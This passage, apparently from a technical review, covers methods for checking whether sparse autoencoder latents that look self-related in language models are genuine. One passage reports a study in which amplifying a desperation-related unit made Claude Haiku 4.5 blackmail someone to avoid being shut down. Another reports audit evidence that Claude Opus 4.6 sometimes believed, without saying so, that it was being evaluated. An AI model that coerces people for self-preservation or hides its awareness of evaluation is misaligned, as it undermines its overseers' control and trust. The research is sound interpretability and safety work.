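Suppose a dictionary has 65,536 latents, and 0.5% of them (about 328) get a self-related label for superficial reasons, such as responding to the word "feel". If a search finds these and 8 latents that belong to a real self-monitoring mechanism, only about 2% of the 336 latents found are genuine.

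Now suppose a test passes 80% of genuine latents and 5% of spurious ones. On average, it leaves 6.4 genuine latents and 16.4 spurious ones, so about 28% of the remaining finds are genuine. An independent test with the same pass rates raises this to about 86%. In terms of odds, each test multiplies the ratio of genuine to spurious latents by 16:

$$\frac{8}{328} \times \frac{0.80}{0.05} \times \frac{0.80}{0.05} \approx 6.2$$

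The last factor is correct only if a spurious latent that passed one test is no more likely than other spurious latents to pass the next. Many pairs of tests don't meet this condition. For example, one test might score a latent's label on passages about feelings, and another might steer the model with the latent and count words about feelings in the output. A latent for the word "feel" could easily pass both. If every spurious latent that passed the first test also passed the second, only about 24% of the survivors would be genuine. That is slightly lower than after one test, because the second test would have rejected some genuine latents and no spurious ones.

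Even if the dictionary had no genuine self-monitoring latents, an average of 0.8 spurious ones would pass two independent tests, so a single latent that passed both would be weak evidence. Researchers can also weaken a test without noticing by trying five independent versions of it and reporting whichever one works, which raises a spurious latent's chance of passing from 5% to about 23%.

### Knockoffs

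A search through thousands of latents will find some that match any property by chance. At the usual 5% significance level, 65,536 irrelevant latents would produce about 3,300 apparent matches. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method for choosing among many variables.

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent's activity. It has the same correlations with the other latents as the original, but researchers generate it without using the property they want to predict. They then train one classifier on the originals and knockoffs together and compare the weights it gives to each latent, $\beta_j$, and to its knockoff, $\tilde{\beta}_j$:

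$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, and $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are flukes. The method selects every latent with $W_j \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of latents with } W_j \leq -\tau}{\text{number of latents with } W_j \geq \tau} \leq q$$

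and $q$ is the share of false discoveries that the researchers are willing to accept.

Enkhbayar used an SAE for the small model Pythia 70M to try to predict whether each of 4,096 sentences from movie reviews was positive or negative. With $q$ at 10%, the method selected 129 of the 512 latents tested.

The other 75% may still carry relevant signal, although Enkhbayar concludes that they don't, because the method limits false discoveries but not misses. If an SAE has split a property into latents that largely duplicate one another, each adds little information beyond the others, and the method could miss them all. The limit on false discoveries also assumes that the knockoffs imitate the real latents well. Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-shaped distribution, but most latents are zero most of the time.

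The method needs more examples than latents, so Enkhbayar tested only the 512 most active of 32,768 latents. A rarely active self-monitoring latent would probably not have been among them.

Knockoffs also protect only against chance associations. In a search for latents that predict failed recall, a latent for obscure names would count as a correct discovery, so matched questions are still necessary.

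### Feature sensitivity

Automatic labels come from passages that activate a latent, so they don't show whether the latent misses similar passages. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test this by giving a language model 15 short passages that activate a latent and having it write 10 new ones of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. They leave the label out of the prompt because, in early trials, labels were often too broad and made the new passages less likely to activate the latent.

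In an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested latents had labels that scored at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. The quality of the new passages doesn't seem to explain this, because human raters judged 79% of those that didn't activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did.

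Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. We would expect this drop if absorption leaves more gaps in larger SAEs. Sensitivity also fell with size in Matryoshka SAEs, which researchers designed partly to reduce absorption.

The test excludes many of the latents that matter most for self-monitoring. To be included, a latent had to be active at least 15 times in 2 million tokens. It also had to remain active on at least 90% of its examples after Tian and colleagues cut them to about 20 tokens. In the SAEs with a million latents, 79% of the latents did not meet these requirements. A latent that tracks a rare signal, or one that builds up over a long conversation, would probably have been excluded.

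Low sensitivity can also be a good sign in a self-monitoring latent. Suppose a latent is active when the model fails to recall a fact, and its examples are all questions about little-known chemists. A language model writes ten more such questions, and the model under study happens to know the answers to six. A good monitoring latent should be active only on the other four, for a sensitivity of 0.4, while a latent for little-known chemists would score 1.0. Researchers should therefore check which questions the model fails, calculate sensitivity on those alone, and confirm that the latent is inactive on the rest.

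### What a latent reads and writes

A latent's weights provide evidence that doesn't depend on which passages are chosen. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compare each latent's encoder row with the vectors for input tokens to see which tokens tend to activate it. They also use the model's final step to convert the latent's decoder direction into token scores, which show which tokens it promotes.

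Some latents instead affect where later attention heads look. For a head in the next layer with query matrix $W_Q$ and key matrix $W_K$, Liu and Deng calculate

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q\,d_i)\cdot(W_K\,d_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the head's query and key vectors. If $s_{ij}$ is high compared with the scores for other latents, a token on which latent $i$ is active will tend to draw information from tokens on which latent $j$ is active.

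In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, about a quarter of the latents promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as words for cold things, though this share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose. In 88 to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model and layer, removing one of these latents changed the score of its main token more than removing a comparable latent did. Removing latents with a specialized role in attention also affected attention much more than removing comparable latents did.

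This analysis could quickly identify a self-related latent that is only about vocabulary. If its encoder matches "feel" and "feeling" and its decoder promotes "feelings", there is little reason to look for self-monitoring. But most latents in the Gemma models promote no coherent group of tokens, so finding a latent that doesn't promote one doesn't show that it is a monitor. The analysis also leaves out the MLPs, so it would miss much of the circuit that detects injected concepts in Gemma 3 27B.

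#### Downstream connections

Researchers at Anthropic reported a related method in May 2026. It ranks the later units that a transcoder unit connects to by the strength of the connection and how often the two units are active together. These rankings can distinguish units that look nearly the same by other measures.

For example, two units had similar examples and promoted similar tokens, all related to "green". When the researchers asked the model for the color of grass, suppressing the first unit changed its answer to "red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second unit mainly connected to units for web color codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing the second unit changed the answer to the code for blue.

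To see how well this works in general, they collected ten groups of three to five similar units, only one of which affected the model's answer to a particular prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the units in each group. A score of 0 means Claude always put the right unit first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information given about each unit | Average score |
|---|---|
| Example passages | 0.457 |
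| Example passages and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Example passages and downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Example passages, the usual basis for automatic labels, were hardly better than guessing. Downstream connections helped, but the best score was still poor, and ten groups is a small sample.

The researchers also compared several units related to desperation in a scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. One unit's connections suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to units about discussing it. Only amplifying the first unit made the model blackmail someone. This separates desperation as a topic from desperation that affects behavior, but it doesn't show that the first unit monitors a state of the network, because the researchers supplied the unit's activity themselves and didn't test what normally produces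 it.

### Comparison with supervised probes

A probe trained on the full activation can detect a signal that the dictionary has split, absorbed or left out. It is also a hard baseline to beat. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared ordinary probes with probes trained on SAE latents, including when data was scarce, labels were noisy or test examples differed from training examples, and found that the SAE probes did worse. On other tasks, such as finding spurious correlations, SAEs initially looked promising, but simple methods achieved similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a pattern in the same project, with apparent SAE advantages disappearing once the researchers found a strong enough alternative.

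The same probe can show how much of a signal the dictionary captures. If a linear probe has weights $w$, its score on an activation divides exactly into a part from the reconstruction and a part from the error:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot e(x)$$

Suppose a probe for failed recall scores 2.0 higher, on average, on questions the model fails than on questions it answers correctly. If 1.6 of this difference comes from the reconstruction, the latents carry most of the signal, and researchers should look for a group of latents that together match it. If 1.6 comes from the reconstruction error, searching the latents' labels is unlikely to help.

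A probe trained on the sparse autoencoder's error alone can't show that the reconstruction lost information about self-monitoring, because the error can carry some of the same information as the reconstruction. Researchers should also repeat the training with shuffled labels. With thousands of dimensions and a few hundred examples, a probe can fit its training data perfectly even if the labels are unrelated to the inputs.

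A probe still needs labeled examples of the state, and its success doesn't show that the model uses the signal.

### Selective latents with small effects

When a latent passes these tests, researchers usually remove it next to see whether the model's behavior changes. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) shows why a single removal experiment isn't enough. The study used GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When Tom and Jane went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", which the model should complete with "Jane". An SAE trained on these sentences had latents that were strongly active only when a particular name was the right answer.

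Removing one of these latents reduced the model's preference for the right name, but the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts when 15 were removed at once. Among the ten latents studied most closely, the two most selective had the smallest effects, and selectivity correlated with effect size at −0.56. With only ten latents, the 95% interval runs from about −0.88 to 0.11, so the correlation could be due to chance.

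The effect of rewording is more worrying. When Munigety restructured the sentences, the latents remained strongly active, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. For the name "Sid", it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. So a latent can detect the same thing in both versions of a sentence even though the model depends on it much less in one. Researchers who find that removing a self-monitoring latent changes the model's refusals should repeat the experiment with reworded questions.

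The SAE was small and trained on a narrow task, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere. Munigety also recommends deciding in advance what would count as a detection, which would prevent researchers from trying several versions of a test and reporting only the one that works.

### Whether SAE benchmarks are reliable

Someone looking for a self-monitoring feature might choose the SAE with the best SAEBench scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six SAEBench measures by scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds, tracking scores during training, and comparing scores with the true quality of SAEs trained on artificial data.

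Two measures, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, failed badly. The first tests whether removing the latents for one category, such as a profession, damages a probe for that category more than it damages probes for the others. The second starts with a probe that has learned a false association, such as that all doctors are men, and tests whether removing latents corrects it. When Chanin removed 500 latents, both scores got worse as the SAEs trained, as if training had harmed the SAEs. On the artificial data, a perfect SAE scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

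The most reliable measure was a version of k-sparse probing that uses 113 datasets. Its score varied by only about 0.2% between runs, but it still had trouble separating similar SAEs. In a comparison of four Matryoshka variants, only 7 of 34 scores clearly distinguished between them, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction.

Automatic label scores were also stable, averaging 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. But Chanin couldn't check them against ground truth, because the artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe. A stable score can still measure the wrong thing, as it did in the fuzzing runs where the middle token revealed the answer.

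Apart from the repeated scoring, Chanin's tests on a real model used only Gemma 2 2B, and they didn't cover SAEBench's absorption measure. They still show that small differences in benchmark scores are a poor reason to prefer one dictionary over another. The scores are even weaker evidence of whether a particular latent is genuine.

### Other ways to read activations

Methods that don't use a sparse dictionary are useful as cross-checks because they aren't subject to splitting or absorption. One such method is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Munigety explains that it is trained on questions whose answers are known from the original text. That text usually doesn't show whether a model has noticed its own mistake, so an oracle's answer to that question would be an extrapolation.

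Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers. They train two copies of a model together. One, $V$, turns an activation into a written description, and the other, $R$, turns the description back into an activation. Training makes this error small:

$$\lVert x - R(V(x)) \rVert_2^2$$

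During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported the findings with independent methods.

The descriptions also contain false claims about the text the model was reading, and Munigety notes that the rate of these errors does not fall with training. Claims are more reliable when they concern broad themes rather than specific details, and when they recur on neighboring tokens.

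For self-monitoring, a more serious problem is that the descriptions may share the automatic labelers' bias toward dramatic readings, such as describing two conflicting answers as "the model feels torn." If so, a description's agreement with a label is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests. One possible check is to delete the phrase about feeling torn and run the edited description back through $R$. If the reconstruction doesn't get worse, the phrase probably added no information.

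The Jacobian lens is another cross-check. The original version averages over many token positions, some of which add a lot of noise. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version that sorts the activations into clusters and mostly discards the clusters that give poor results. It finds the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably.

A more radical alternative is to return to the network's own neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers misread much of the early evidence for superposition, and that most neurons are now understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters. If this is right, researchers could look for a self-monitoring mechanism directly in the neurons, and would have more reason to suspect that a latent with no counterpart there is an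 artifact.

### Where the laboratories stand

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority "for the moment" after Smith and colleagues on the team found that simple probes were better than SAEs at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts. In December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained that the team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks toward problems with measurable practical results.

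Anthropic has more recently moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main goal used to be to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now concentrates on safety work that should be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of detail. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so inspecting their activations matters more.

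SAEs may still be useful despite both changes. Anthropic published work on turn-averaged SAEs as recently as June 2026, and DeepMind's main test concerned a concept that researchers could already label. But investigators can no longer assume that better dictionaries will soon resolve doubts about a self-related latent, so it makes sense to test for each artifact separately.

### Which test exposes which artifact

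| Artifact | False positive it can cause | Miss it can cause | Test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature splitting | A combination of ordinary parts looks like a special latent for the AI's feelings | Removing one fragment of a confidence signal has almost no effect | Compare seeds and dictionary sizes, then remove the whole subspace |
| Feature absorption | A narrow latent that contains a general direction looks like a self-preservation module | The general latent is silent in conversations about AI | Measure sensitivity on new texts where a probe detects the state |
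| Dead latents and rare signals | Common themes such as robots and ghosts dominate the search results | A rare signal has no latent | Train a probe on the full activation, using text the model wrote |
| Dense latents | A latent for position in the text looks like growing self-awareness | Researchers discard a constant confidence signal as noise | Compare equally long conversations on other subjects, then remove the dense subspace |
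| Reconstruction error | A larger error in conversations about AI looks like a hidden inner state | A small but important signal is missing from the latents | Divide a probe's score between reconstruction and error, using matched texts |
| Dictionaries that reflect the text | A latent for "feel" gets a high-scoring label about inner experience | A latent for a real internal state gets a topic label | Use matched texts and a randomized model, then check what the latent reads and writes |
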